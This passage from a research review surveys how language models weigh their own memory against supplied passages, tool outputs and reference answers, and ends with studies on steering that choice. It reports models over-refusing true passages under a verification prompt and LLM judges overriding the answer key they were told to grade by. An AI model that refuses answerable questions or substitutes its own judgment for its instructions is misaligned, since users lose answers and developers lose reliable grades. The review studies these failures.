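Prompts that ask a model to check the passage often also indicate which source should take priority. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tried to separate the request to check from the ranking of sources. They took 3,629 questions about dated news events and had Gemini 3 Flash write three passages of similar length for each: one that supports the true answer, one that supports a false answer, and one that lacks the answer.

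About half of the questions (1,827) come from events between January 2020 and April 2024, before the knowledge cutoffs (the dates when training data ends) of the five models tested on them. The other 1,802 come from events between November 2024 and April 2026, after the cutoffs of all six models in the study.

Of the two main prompts, Baseline says that the passage may be wrong and tells the model, in a conflict, to "provide the answer you believe is correct". It therefore already ranks memory above the passage. Verify tells the model to check whether the passage is sufficient, consistent and trustworthy, to use it as the "primary basis" for the decision, and to refuse if the passage fails the check. Verify also lets the model use its own knowledge to detect obvious contradictions or unsupported claims.

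One question was whom Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US health department. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra without a passage. It gave the same answer under the Baseline prompt with a passage that named Julian Castro, but under the Verify prompt, with the same passage, it answered Castro.

The table gives the share of replies that adopted the false answer when the passage was false, and the share that were correct when the passage was true. Each cell shows the change from Baseline to Verify, in percent.

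| Model | False answer adopted, before cutoff | Correct with true passage, before cutoff | False answer adopted, after cutoff | Correct with true passage, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9 → 87.0 | 85.8 → 64.2 | 80.5 → 94.2 | 86.2 → 83.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 → 74.8 | 92.3 → 62.5 | 92.0 → 91.2 | 86.9 → 78.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.9 → 86.8 | 77.4 → 55.9 | 93.4 → 89.0 | 82.7 → 63.4 |
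| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 → 86.8 | 82.9 → 65.0 | 88.8 → 76.9 | 82.0 → 62.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1 → 91.6 | 84.2 → 65.8 | 94.1 → 94.0 | 86.6 → 82.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | – | 71.6 → 60.9 | 71.6 → 56.0 |

#### Events before the cutoff

On the older events, Verify made all five models worse, with both false and true passages. False passages did the most damage on questions the model could answer unaided. On those questions, the share of false answers o4-mini adopted rose by 60 points, from about 22% to 82%, compared with a rise of 41 points on questions it could not answer unaided. For GPT-5.1, the rises were 37 and 14 points. Of the 599 questions on which GPT-5.1 newly adopted the false answer, it had answered 552 correctly under Baseline.

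Under the Verify prompt, a model that finds the passage unreliable must refuse and cannot give the right answer instead. This makes some loss of correct answers unavoidable, but the model never has to adopt the false answer because it can always refuse.

When the passage was true, models mostly made the opposite error and refused to answer. Of the correct answers that GPT-5.1 lost in the move to Verify, 97.5% became refusals. Sometimes a model made both errors on the same question. When asked which caucus two members of Congress tried to form in April 2021, o4-mini refused to answer from the true passage, which named the America First Caucus, but accepted "Freedom First Caucus" from the false one.

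The passages may explain part of this. Under Verify, o4-mini gave the false passage's answer 87% of the time but the true passage's answer only 64% of the time. This gap is more likely to come from the false passages stating their answers more plainly than from the model's memory, which favours the true answer. Software checked only that each true passage contained the words of the answer, not that the passage supported it, so some of the refusals may have been justified.

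#### Events after the cutoff

The pattern changed on questions about events that the models had not seen in training. Without a passage, the models answered between 1.3% and 10.0% of these questions correctly, so Verify had few correct memories to displace. It still raised the rate at which o4-mini adopted false answers by 13.7 points, but it made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or GPT-4.1 mini and lowered the rate for the other three models.

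The models that adopted fewer false answers did so by refusing to answer rather than by answering correctly. Under Verify, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped giving a false answer in 247 cases, of which it refused in 243 and answered correctly in four. It also refused to answer from 290 true passages that it had previously used correctly.

Whether Verify is worth using depends on what share of the passages are false. With it, Claude gives 10.7 fewer wrong answers per 100 false passages, but also 15.6 fewer right answers per 100 true passages. Pham Van and Tran score a refusal halfway between a right answer and a wrong one. Counting only these two effects, Verify improves the score when more than about 59% of the passages are false, and people would rarely choose to search a collection that unreliable.

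#### Four prompts compared

To find out which part of Verify mattered, Lai and Huang added two prompts. Passage-first tells the model to prefer the passage in a conflict, without asking for a check. Soft asks the model to weigh the passage against its own knowledge and to prefer its knowledge if the passage seems wrong. They ran all four prompts on the 902 most recent questions, with these rates of adopting the false answer:

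| Model | Soft: memory favoured, with weighing | Baseline: memory wins, no check | Verify: passage wins, with a check | Passage-first: passage wins, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.0% | 82.3% | 95.6% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.8% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.6% | 95.1% | 92.2% | 97.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 90.7% | 79.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.5% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 97.5% |

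Telling models that the passage takes priority raised adoption in every model, and switching from that prompt to Verify lowered it in every model. For o4-mini, passage priority added 15.1 points and switching to Verify removed only 1.8, leaving adoption 13.3 points above Baseline. For Llama 4 Maverick, passage priority added 6.0 points and switching to Verify removed 17.5, leaving adoption 11.5 points below Baseline.

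This supports the idea that the two parts of the prompt have opposite effects, but the comparison doesn't fully separate them. When a passage is insufficient, the model must refuse under Verify but can try its own knowledge under Passage-first. The drop between them could therefore come from the instruction to refuse rather than the check.

Two other checking prompts let o4-mini return to its own knowledge if the passage failed the check, and neither named the passage as the primary source. Adoption was still 89.5% with one and 93.0% with the other, above the Baseline rate of 82.3%. Telling a model to use a passage that passes a check may itself favour the passage, since a fluent false account can pass.

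The comparison also covers only recent events, about which the models knew little. Nobody ran Passage-first on the questions about older events, where the rise was much larger, though it is reasonable to suspect that passage priority caused that rise too.

#### Putting memory first

Another prompt, Adversarial-Aware, warns the model that the passage may be "deliberately misleading" and tells it to put its own knowledge first. The researchers tested it on the older questions that each model had answered correctly under Baseline but got wrong under Verify after reading the false passage. It restored the correct answers to between 82.5% (DeepSeek V3) and 98.9% (GPT-5.1) of these questions, so the models could still recall most of the correct answers despite the false passage.

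That recovery rate overstates the new prompt's benefit, because it covers only questions already answered correctly under Baseline, another prompt that favours memory. Comparing the new prompt with Baseline is a harder test, and the new prompt still did better. On the older questions that GPT-5.1 could answer unaided, adoption fell from 33.1% under Baseline to 12.9%. For DeepSeek V3, it fell from 63.2% to 29.8%. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than a percentage point in all five models.

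On recent events, the Adversarial-Aware prompt, which gives memory priority, lowered adoption of false answers from 82.3% to 75.2% for o4-mini, the only model tested. It also lowered accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points. This result fits the reliability rule for fact-defined tasks, because memory is of little use for events it does not cover.

Lai and Huang counted only the true answer as correct, even when the prompt gave the passage priority. A model that gives the false passage's answer under Passage-first is following its instructions, so its 97% rate is evidence that the prompt is poorly suited to the task, not that the model failed to follow the prompt.

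The passages also have no publisher, date or second document, so a model has little to check them against except its own memory. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and graded the replies. GPT-5.1 agreed with its grades on 92% of a 200-reply sample, but no person reviewed the grades. All the models are older than the strongest ones now available.

### Questions that need a fact from each source

Ranking the sources does not help when a question requires both. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, built a test called EchoQA that includes such questions. In one, the model must give the occupation of a frequent collaborator of an invented "PersonA". The passage, which contradicts nothing in the model's memory, identifies the collaborator as Eleanor Davis, and the model must recall that she is a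 cartoonist and illustrator.

The researchers first asked each model about the fact it would have to remember, and kept only the facts it got right. They then asked the combined question in multiple-choice form, with "unknown" as an option. The standard instruction already told the model to combine the supplied information with its own knowledge. A stronger version added that the information was not sufficient and that the model should also use its own knowledge.

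The table shows how often models chose "unknown" on questions about invented organisms derived from real biology.

| Model | No passage | Passage with one fact, standard instruction | Passage with one fact, stronger instruction | Passage with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 66% | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 60% | 27% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46% | 76% | 68% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 63% | 24% | under 1% |
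| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 59% | 34% | 13% |
| Qwen2 7B | 40% | 81% | 74% | 29% |

Supplying a useful fact made five of the six models more likely to say that they did not know. Cheng and colleagues examined 200 questions that Llama 3.1 70B had answered correctly without a passage but incorrectly with one. In 93.5% of them, the model relied on the passage and the answer options, and stated that the information was insufficient.

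In one case, the model was asked what the roosting partner of *Myotis lucifralis*, an invented bat, eats. Without a passage, the model treated the invented bat as a real one, *Myotis lucifugus*, reasoned that bats eat insects and correctly chose a family of moths. When given a passage that identified the partner as another real bat, *Myotis nattereri*, the model replied "unknown" because the passage did not list that bat's prey.

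The first of those answers was a lucky guess from a similar name, so the fall in performance partly reflects lost guesses. The comparison with passages containing all the facts is better evidence that models failed to supply the missing one. But that gap may also exist because recalling a fact in the middle of a chain of reasoning is harder than answering a direct question about it, with or without a passage. A test with two remembered facts and no passage would have helped separate these causes. The initial screening was also multiple-choice, so some models may have passed it by guessing.

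#### Irrelevant passages

A simpler test in EchoQA, without the chain of reasoning, gave each model questions it had already answered correctly by itself, along with one to four irrelevant passages. On the PopQA questions, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 50% of the time and Qwen2 7B 81% of the time, although they were instructed to use their own knowledge. For o1-preview, a model trained to reason before answering, the figure was 6%.

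When the models first had to write down what they knew, the rate fell below 5% for all six. They could evidently still access this knowledge, and only their use of it had changed. In Xie and colleagues' study, ChatGPT also tended to neglect its memory when given an irrelevant passage, so this can happen even when the passage doesn't contradict what the model knows.

Having models first write down what they remembered was less effective when the passage did contradict it. With that instruction, most models kept their answers in over 60% of conflicts about common-sense facts, such as whether fog forms more readily in damp places. Few did so for scientific or encyclopedic facts. Cheng and colleagues suspect this is because common-sense facts appear more often in training text. Their PopQA results fit this explanation, since memorisation ratios were nearly twice as high for the most popular subjects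 as for the least popular.

#### Recalling a fact in order to search

The model can also do the two steps in reverse, using a remembered fact to work out what to look for. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as "What is the favorite thing of the person who wrote The Stranger?" The model had to recall Albert Camus and then find an invented sentence about Camus's favourite thing in a long text. The researchers added up to three similar sentences about other people to prevent the model from just picking any sentence about a favourite thing.

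With three such decoys and replies limited to 64 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B both scored about 75%. The Qwen2.5 models improved with size, from 77% at 7B to 86% at 14B and 99% at 72B. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both scored above 98% when the question named its target directly, so their earlier errors did not come from difficulty finding the sentence.

The 99% result shows that some language models can combine the two sources, which suggests that adding text does not inevitably make a model neglect its memory. The result does not directly contradict the EchoQA results, because the models differ and a recalled author is an easier starting point than an obscure fact about an animal.

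Fu and colleagues also found that improving one skill can harm the other. A method that helped two models find information in long texts made them worse at answering from memory when the text was irrelevant, because they picked up wrong answers from the text. Developers who test only retrieval would miss this decline. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses training instead of prompts to balance the two skills, rewarding models for resisting misleading text while still using helpful text.

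### Conflicts with the output of a tool

Besides reading retrieved passages, many models can call a calculator, run code or query a database, and the result may contradict the answer they would have given without the tool. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, asked seven models each question twice, once using only memory and once using only tools, and recorded how often the two answers differed.

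The rate of disagreement often exceeded 70% in arithmetic and algorithmic problems, was about 50–60% in questions that chain several facts, and fell to 30–40% in common-sense reasoning. Disagreement was most common in mathematics and science and far less common in the humanities and social sciences. The paper reports an overall average of 49.8%, but the rates in its table average 39.9%, so these figures need some caution.

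The breakdown shows where conflicts arise, but the researchers reported source preferences only for each model as a whole, so their results cannot show whether models favour tools for arithmetic and memory for history.

The results do show that a rule such as "trust the calculator" cannot suit every model. GPT-4o's tool-based answer was right and its remembered answer wrong on 7.2% of all questions, while the reverse was true on 2.7%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model adapted for tool use, the figures were 1.2% and 38.1%. A calculator is equally accurate whichever model uses it, so the Llama model's tool-based errors probably came from how it called the tool or read the output.

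## Grading answers against a supplied reference

Developers often use one language model, called a judge, to grade another's answers. The judge reads a question, a candidate answer and a reference answer from the test's answer key, then decides whether the candidate is correct. If the grade is defined as agreement with the key, the task is passage-defined, and the reference is the passage. For example, if the key lists Ridley Scott as the director of *The Dark Knight*, the judge should mark "Ridley Scott" correct and "Christopher Nolan" incorrect.

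### The swapped-reference test

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (*Judging Against the Reference*, 2026) tested whether thirteen language models acting as judges still grade by the supplied reference when it contradicts their memory. They took 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, PopQA and the science question set SciQ, and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. For each question they produced a false reference, and GPT-4o wrote two candidate answers, one matching the true reference and one matching the false one.

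The researchers made the false references in two main ways. A random swap is the answer to another question in the same set, while a plausible swap is a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. For a question about who won the best-goalkeeper award at the 2006 football World Cup, the original reference is Gianluigi Buffon, the random swap is Joyce John II, who was not a footballer, and the plausible swap is Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. The researchers kept a plausible swap only if none of the thirteen judges accepted it as the true answer.

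Another question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Shere Khan, and the random swap is Bing Russell, an American actor. Two references and two candidates give four pairings:

| Reference | Candidate's answer | Right grade | Grade from memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect | Incorrect |
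| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect | Correct |

For each kind of reference, the researchers averaged a judge's accuracy over the two candidates, then compared the results:

accuracy gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

With swapped references, a judge that graded entirely from memory would score 0%, and one that marked every candidate incorrect would score 50%. The second judge would also score 50% with the original references, so the gap between its two scores would be zero even though its grades were useless. A small gap therefore indicates good grading only if accuracy is also high. On SciQ with plausible swaps, GPT-4o had a larger gap than Llama 3.1 8B (22.0 points versus 9.2) but graded the swapped items more accurately (77.1% versus 64.0%).

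### Which judges failed, and how

The table gives the accuracy gap in percentage points for six of the judges.

| Judge | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.1 | 16.4 | 13.0 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 13.0 | 1.4 |
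| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 13.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | −0.1 |

In Lee and colleagues' results, GPT-5's accuracy on SciQ fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, which doesn't fit their statement that every judge lost substantial accuracy and that greater capacity does not cure the problem. They are right that size alone is not enough. Llama 3.3 70B had a larger gap on SciQ than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, at 59.8 points against 48.0.

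The thinking version of Qwen3-30B, which reasons before it answers, lost far less than the ordinary version. But the two are separately trained models, so the extra reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

Overall accuracy also doesn't distinguish between two opposite kinds of error. The next table shows results on SciQ with randomly swapped references. A perfect judge would score 100% in both columns.

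| Judge | Marked the matching answer correct | Marked the true answer incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking version | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o usually rejected both candidates, as though an answer had to match the key and be true. The thinking version of Qwen3-4B usually accepted both, as though meeting either condition were enough. Their overall accuracies were fairly close, at 49.8% and 58.3%, but with a faulty key GPT-4o would mark too many answers wrong and the Qwen model would mark too many right. Neither model was grading only from memory, because that would have produced low figures in both columns.

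### Why implausible references do more harm

Random swaps usually caused larger gaps than plausible ones. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because an absurd reference conflicts more sharply with what the judge knows. Models in *ClashEval* also resisted larger errors more than smaller ones.

The same idea helps explain why SciQ was the hardest set. Most PopQA swaps replaced one person with another, which can still be plausible because a different person could have directed a film. Only four of the SciQ answers were people, compared with 585 in PopQA, and a science term taken from another question may make no sense as an answer. GPT-4o's own answer also disagreed with the original key on only 96 SciQ questions, compared with 355 PopQA questions, so on SciQ it more often had the right answer in memory when given a false one.

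In another test, the researchers replaced people's names with either very famous or very obscure ones. The gap was larger with famous names, such as when the key gave Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man, presumably because the judges' memory held enough about Johnson to rule him out. On FreshQA, judges followed the key most readily on fast-changing facts, where their memory was least likely to be current.

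#### When the swap matches the judge's answer

Swapping the reference might harm grading for reasons unrelated to memory, such as awkward wording. To check, Lee and colleagues replaced the original reference with the judge's own answer on questions where the two differed. For example, the original reference for a question about the separation of church and state was "separationism", but GPT-4o answered "secularism", so "secularism" became the new reference. On Natural Questions, the gap almost disappeared.

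This shows that replacing a reference does not by itself confuse a judge. It is weaker evidence that contradiction alone causes the failures. On these questions, the original reference was the one that contradicted the judge's answer, so if any contradiction were enough, the judges should have graded worse with the original than with the swap, but they did about equally well with both. The judges had missed these questions, so their memories of the answers may have been weak, and the original references were at least sensible answers. Large failures seem to require a firm memory, an implausible reference, or both.

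### What the prompt remedies achieved

The standard grading prompt was a widely used template that OpenAI wrote for its SimpleQA test. The researchers tried four alternatives on GPT-4o. One included a note that the reference might differ from the model's own knowledge and that only the reference counted. Another included graded examples with false references, among them the one naming Joyce John II. The other two required written reasoning before the grade, either once or several times with a majority vote. The table gives the accuracy gaps in points.

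| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Only the reference counts | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Graded examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Reasoning first | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning with majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The explicit rule was the only remedy that helped in all four columns, and it helped very little with plausible swaps. Graded examples did almost nothing. Reasoning reduced the gap for plausible swaps but widened it to 66.2 points for random swaps on SciQ. A gap that large means accuracy on the swapped items was at most 33.8%, which is worse than rejecting every candidate. GPT-4o must often have accepted the true answer even though it didn't match the key.

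The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right grade into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o overrode the reference. In the Mowgli case, it wrote that "the reference entity is incorrect", noted that the candidate answer gave the same name, and marked the candidate incorrect on the grounds that the answer should be Shere Khan.

The choice of grading prompt can matter as much as any of these remedies. Another established prompt, from a 2023 paper by Kamalloo and colleagues, produced a 74.3-point gap on SciQ with random swaps.

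### A smaller check with human graders

Sun and colleagues had the same problem while building an experiment that tests models on the same facts in five different tasks, and they switched most of the tasks to multiple choice to avoid it. They had GPT-4o and two people grade 50 free-text answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and the people, and 0.90 between the two people.

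The difference is only a few answers. If chance alone would produce agreement on a third of the items, these values correspond to about 43 and 47 matching grades out of 50. But the researchers had already tried several grading prompts and kept the one whose grades agreed best with people's. In that prompt, they told the judge to assume the reference was correct and not to fact-check.

In the published example, the question is whether someone can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist, and the reference answer is "Yes." The graded answer, taken from a deliberately implausible passage, was that most sudden tooth pain can be treated at home, with sandpaper for the decay and motor oil for the pain. GPT-4o acknowledged the first part but marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

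That grade was wrong under the prompt's rules, which tolerated false details if the main answer matched. But "Yes" is a reasonable answer to the question, so the case doesn't clearly show a judge rejecting a reference. GPT-4o flagged the details that came with the answer, and a developer who planned to show such answers to patients would want them flagged.

### Misreading the task or failing to suppress memory

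These failures may occur because judges interpret "correct" as true instead of consistent with the key, or because their memory affects the grade even when they correctly interpret the task as grading against the key.

Some of the evidence suggests that the model misreads the instructions. The standard template calls the reference a "gold target" but does not say what to do if it is false. Adding a rule for that case removed 30% to 40% of GPT-4o's gap with random swaps, depending on the question set. In the Mowgli case, GPT-4o compared the two names correctly but then applied the wrong standard, although written reasoning does not always show what determined a verdict.

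Misreading is a less convincing explanation for the errors that remained with the rule in place. GPT-4o still had a gap of 34.1 points on SciQ, and examples that demonstrated the rule did not help. For plausible swaps, the rule removed at most 14% of the gap. Misreading probably caused some of GPT-4o's errors but not all of them. These figures can't measure its share, because a clearer instruction can also be more forceful.

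A more direct test would ask a judge only whether the candidate and the reference give the same answer, without using the word "correct". If the judge succeeded at this but failed at grading, it would be misreading the task. If it failed at both, memory would be the more likely cause.

GPT-5 graded almost perfectly with the standard template, so at least one model could work out which source to use without a rule stating which one. Sun and colleagues suspect that stronger models may be worse judges, because GPT-5.2 was highly sensitive to conflict in their five-task experiment. But that experiment did not involve grading. The GPT-5 result is more direct evidence, and it counts against their suspicion.

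### Whether a judge should flag a wrong reference

Lee and colleagues hold that a judge should follow the reference however implausible it is. But answer keys contain mistakes. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked 40 reference answers in MT-Bench, a popular test of chat models, and found 15 that were wrong or inconsistent. One gave a triangle's area as 0 instead of 3, so a judge following it would penalise models that answered correctly.

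But a judge may be just as wrong as the answer key. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on questions GPT-4o could not answer itself, its agreement with human graders was 0.21 without a reference and 0.67 with one written by a person. A judge can also be confident and wrong. In an example from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a Qwen3 judge called it a "well-documented fact" that Steve Carell voiced a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants*, but search results showed that Johnny Depp voiced the character.

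A judge can avoid this dilemma by grading according to the key and reporting its doubts separately. Suppose 20 of 1,000 references are wrong, and a judge objects to 16 of those and to 49 of the 980 right ones. If it overrules the key whenever it objects, it corrects 16 references and spoils 49. If it flags them instead, a person can check the 65 references and correct the 16 without losing any good ones. With as many errors as in MT-Bench, 375 per 1,000, the same judge would correct 300 and spoil about 31, so even overruling would improve the key. As with other fact-defined tasks, the better policy depends on how reliable the key and the judge are.

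*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers some evidence that flagging can work. OpenAI's o1 reviewed 100 grade-school maths problems along with their official answers and several model responses. It identified invalid questions with 98% precision, meaning nearly all its flags were justified. But of the 30 or so questions that people found invalid, only about one had a wrong answer in the key. Most of the others had grading faults, such as software rejecting an equivalent answer, so the result is only weak evidence of how well o1 detects false references.

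#### When the reference is only one acceptable answer

A reference can also be right but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges given only references mark down correct answers that the references omit, and that averaging several judges does not help because they share the error. *SoK* (2026) notes that in legal examinations a good answer may differ from the reference, and that the grader must justify the mark against a stated standard.

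*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that, on factual questions with one right answer, a judge that saw the reference instead of the source text reached 91.9% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers), compared with 85.2% for one that saw the source text. For news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, a judge that saw a reference summary instead of the article scored 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 of a judge that saw neither. The reference therefore defines what counts as correct only when it contains every acceptable answer, and is otherwise one piece of evidence about whether an answer is acceptable.

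#### Newer judges with ordinary references

Judges seldom depart from the reference when it is genuine. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error, in which the judge relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. The question, "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", was ambiguous, and the answer the judge accepted was right on another reading. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on 4,160 responses. They agreed on 98.2%, although the Gemini grader occasionally used outside knowledge.

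Rare errors can matter when developers use a judge's grades to train another model. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A strict Qwen3.5-9B judge without reference answers rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The Llama model trained on its grades refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, including Rome for the Roman Empire.

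The same judge caused no such loss when it had the references and used its default threshold for accepting answers. Without references, the default threshold also avoided the loss, but the judge accepted so many wrong answers that the Llama model never learned when to abstain. Yue and Vance used only genuine references, so a systematically wrong key could still teach a model the same kind of mistake, even if the judge followed it perfectly.

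## What happens inside the model when it chooses a source

The three regimes that Jeripity Venkata proposes describe which factor matters most when a passage stands alone, when the model has already answered, and when the prompt names a source. They would be more than a convenient grouping if the model used a different process in each case, rather than a single adjustable preference that each regime shifts in a different way. Researchers can investigate this in open models, because they can read and change a model's internal numbers while it runs.

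### Layers, activations and steering

A language model splits its input into tokens and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B), and each layer adds its output to them. The model predicts the next token from the last token's list after the final layer. The numbers at any point in this process are called activations.

Each layer has two main parts. Its attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, such as a name in the passage. Its feed-forward block works on one token at a time and plays a large part in recalling facts from training.

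A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the whole list of activations. To steer a model, researchers add that pattern to the activations or set its strength in them, then let the model continue from there.

### A dial for a stated instruction

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models the same false passage and question under two instructions. With the passage "The capital of France is London", the right answer was "Paris" under "Ignore the context" and "London" under "Only listen to the context". A model got credit for the pair only if it answered correctly under both instructions. Because only the instruction differed, any difference in the activations had to come from it.

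The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on this task, then copied the last token's attention outputs from a run that used one source into a run that used the other. Copying them at layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. But when they switched the model from memory to the passage, the probability of the passage's answer stayed low until after layer 24. They concluded that layers 12 to 16 record which source to use and later layers fetch the answer. The remembered answer and the passage's answer also entered at partly different layers. On this reading, the model has one setting for the source but separate processes for producing the two answers.

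To find the setting itself, they adjusted a single direction at layer 16 until exchanging the amount of it between the two runs also exchanged the answers. They could then remove the instruction from the prompt and set the amount by hand:

steered activations = activations without their component along the direction + *c* × direction

When steered with *c* = 6 for the passage and *c* = −6 for memory, the trained model got 83% of pairs right, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction. The same direction gave 73% in the standard assistant version of Llama, which had no training on the task and did much worse with the written instruction. In the base model, before any assistant training, the direction gave 0% without worked examples, but with ten examples it beat the written instruction. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each had their own effective direction.

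Adjusting this direction also worked in models without the extra training, which suggests that the direction existed before that training. The researchers searched for only one direction, so others may matter too. Adjusting it worked best when the model could copy its answer straight from the passage. Models did better at (5 + 1) ÷ 2 when the passage gave a false final answer than when it gave a false value for 5 + 1 and they had to do the division themselves.

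In Minder and colleagues' experiment, either the prompt or the researcher specifies which source to use, so the results do not show that the model sets this dial by working out what a task needs. They motivate their work with a user who asks for the main argument of an opinion article, which requires the article, and then for criticisms of it, which require outside knowledge, but the experiment contains no such requests.

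Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, argue that one dimension is too few when the sources do not compete. On a single line, moving towards memory means moving away from the passage, so the line cannot represent a question that needs a fact from each. In their tests on four question sets, cases with conflicting, agreeing and complementary sources overlapped along the single direction. Two directions, one for each source, captured nearly all the variation. In 83% to 96% of cases, setting the amount of each direction by hand reproduced the answer the model gave under a written instruction. A single adjustable preference may therefore describe conflicts well without describing how a model combines its sources.

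### A direction computed from averages

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, tested whether a direction found on factual questions would also work on other kinds of tasks. They used questions that a model answered correctly unaided, in five wordings, but wrongly after reading a false passage. They recorded the activations for the last token with and without the passage and subtracted the averages:

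direction = average activations without the passage − average activations with the passage

steered activations = original activations + α × direction

For example, if the activations had only three numbers, the averages might be (2, 0, 1) without the passage and (1, 3, 1) with it. The direction would be (1, −3, 0), and adding it once to (1, 3, 1) would restore (2, 0, 1). A positive α pushes the model towards memory and a negative one towards the passage. The researchers steered only at the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions.

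The table shows the results on passages with swapped names, as the percentage of replies that gave only the requested source's answer.

| Model | Memory's answer, before → after steering to memory | Passage's answer, before → after steering to the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 → 56.8 | 49.4 → 55.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.5 → 54.6 | 36.7 → 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8 → 80.9 | 52.6 → 65.4 |
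| Mistral 7B | 42.2 → 59.0 | 45.8 → 60.2 |

Steering along this direction can make a model more likely to use either the retrieved text or its memory, but it doesn't guarantee either. In every model except Gemma, about 40% to 45% of replies still failed to give only the requested answer. On questions that Llama had answered perfectly without a conflicting passage, steering also lowered its accuracy to between 81% and 98%, depending on the question set and the direction of steering.

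The same direction transferred to other factual question sets, though unevenly. Llama's share of remembered answers rose from 15.8% to 83.9% on one set with coherent false passages, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on a set of short false statements. Gemma's rose from 48.0% to 76.8% on the short statements. According to the paper, the strength of the push was chosen using only the original question set, but an appendix lists different strengths for different sets, so tuning may have contributed to these gains.

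#### Source choice or the presence of a passage

The two kinds of prompt differ in whether they contain a passage, so the direction might partly represent the presence of extra text. To check, Lou and colleagues computed directions from passages that supported the right answer and from irrelevant ones. The conflict direction was the most effective, but when steering to memory, the direction from irrelevant passages achieved 48% to 82% of the conflict direction's gain, depending on the question set. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from making the model behave as though the passage were absent, with a smaller part specific to conflict.

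#### Transfer to retrieval, long conversations and rules

The researchers then applied the direction, without recomputing it, to retrieved documents, long conversations and instructions about the form of a reply. The table gives scores before and after steering on five of their seven tests.

| Model | False documents (RGB) | Web documents (CRAG) | Linking a request to an earlier conversation (LoCoMo-Plus) | Long chat history (LongMemEval) | Writing rules (IFEval) |
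|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 → 82.0 | 23.7 → 25.8 | 32.7 → 36.7 | 43.2 → 45.4 | 33.6 → 35.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.0 → 79.0 | 27.5 → 30.0 | 28.2 → 45.4 | 42.8 → 43.8 | 34.9 → 36.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.0 → 88.0 | 26.6 → 27.7 | 9.2 → 17.2 | 42.0 → 44.2 | 29.2 → 30.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.0 → 86.0 | 27.3 → 28.5 | 32.7 → 35.9 | 40.2 → 41.6 | 25.1 → 29.4 |

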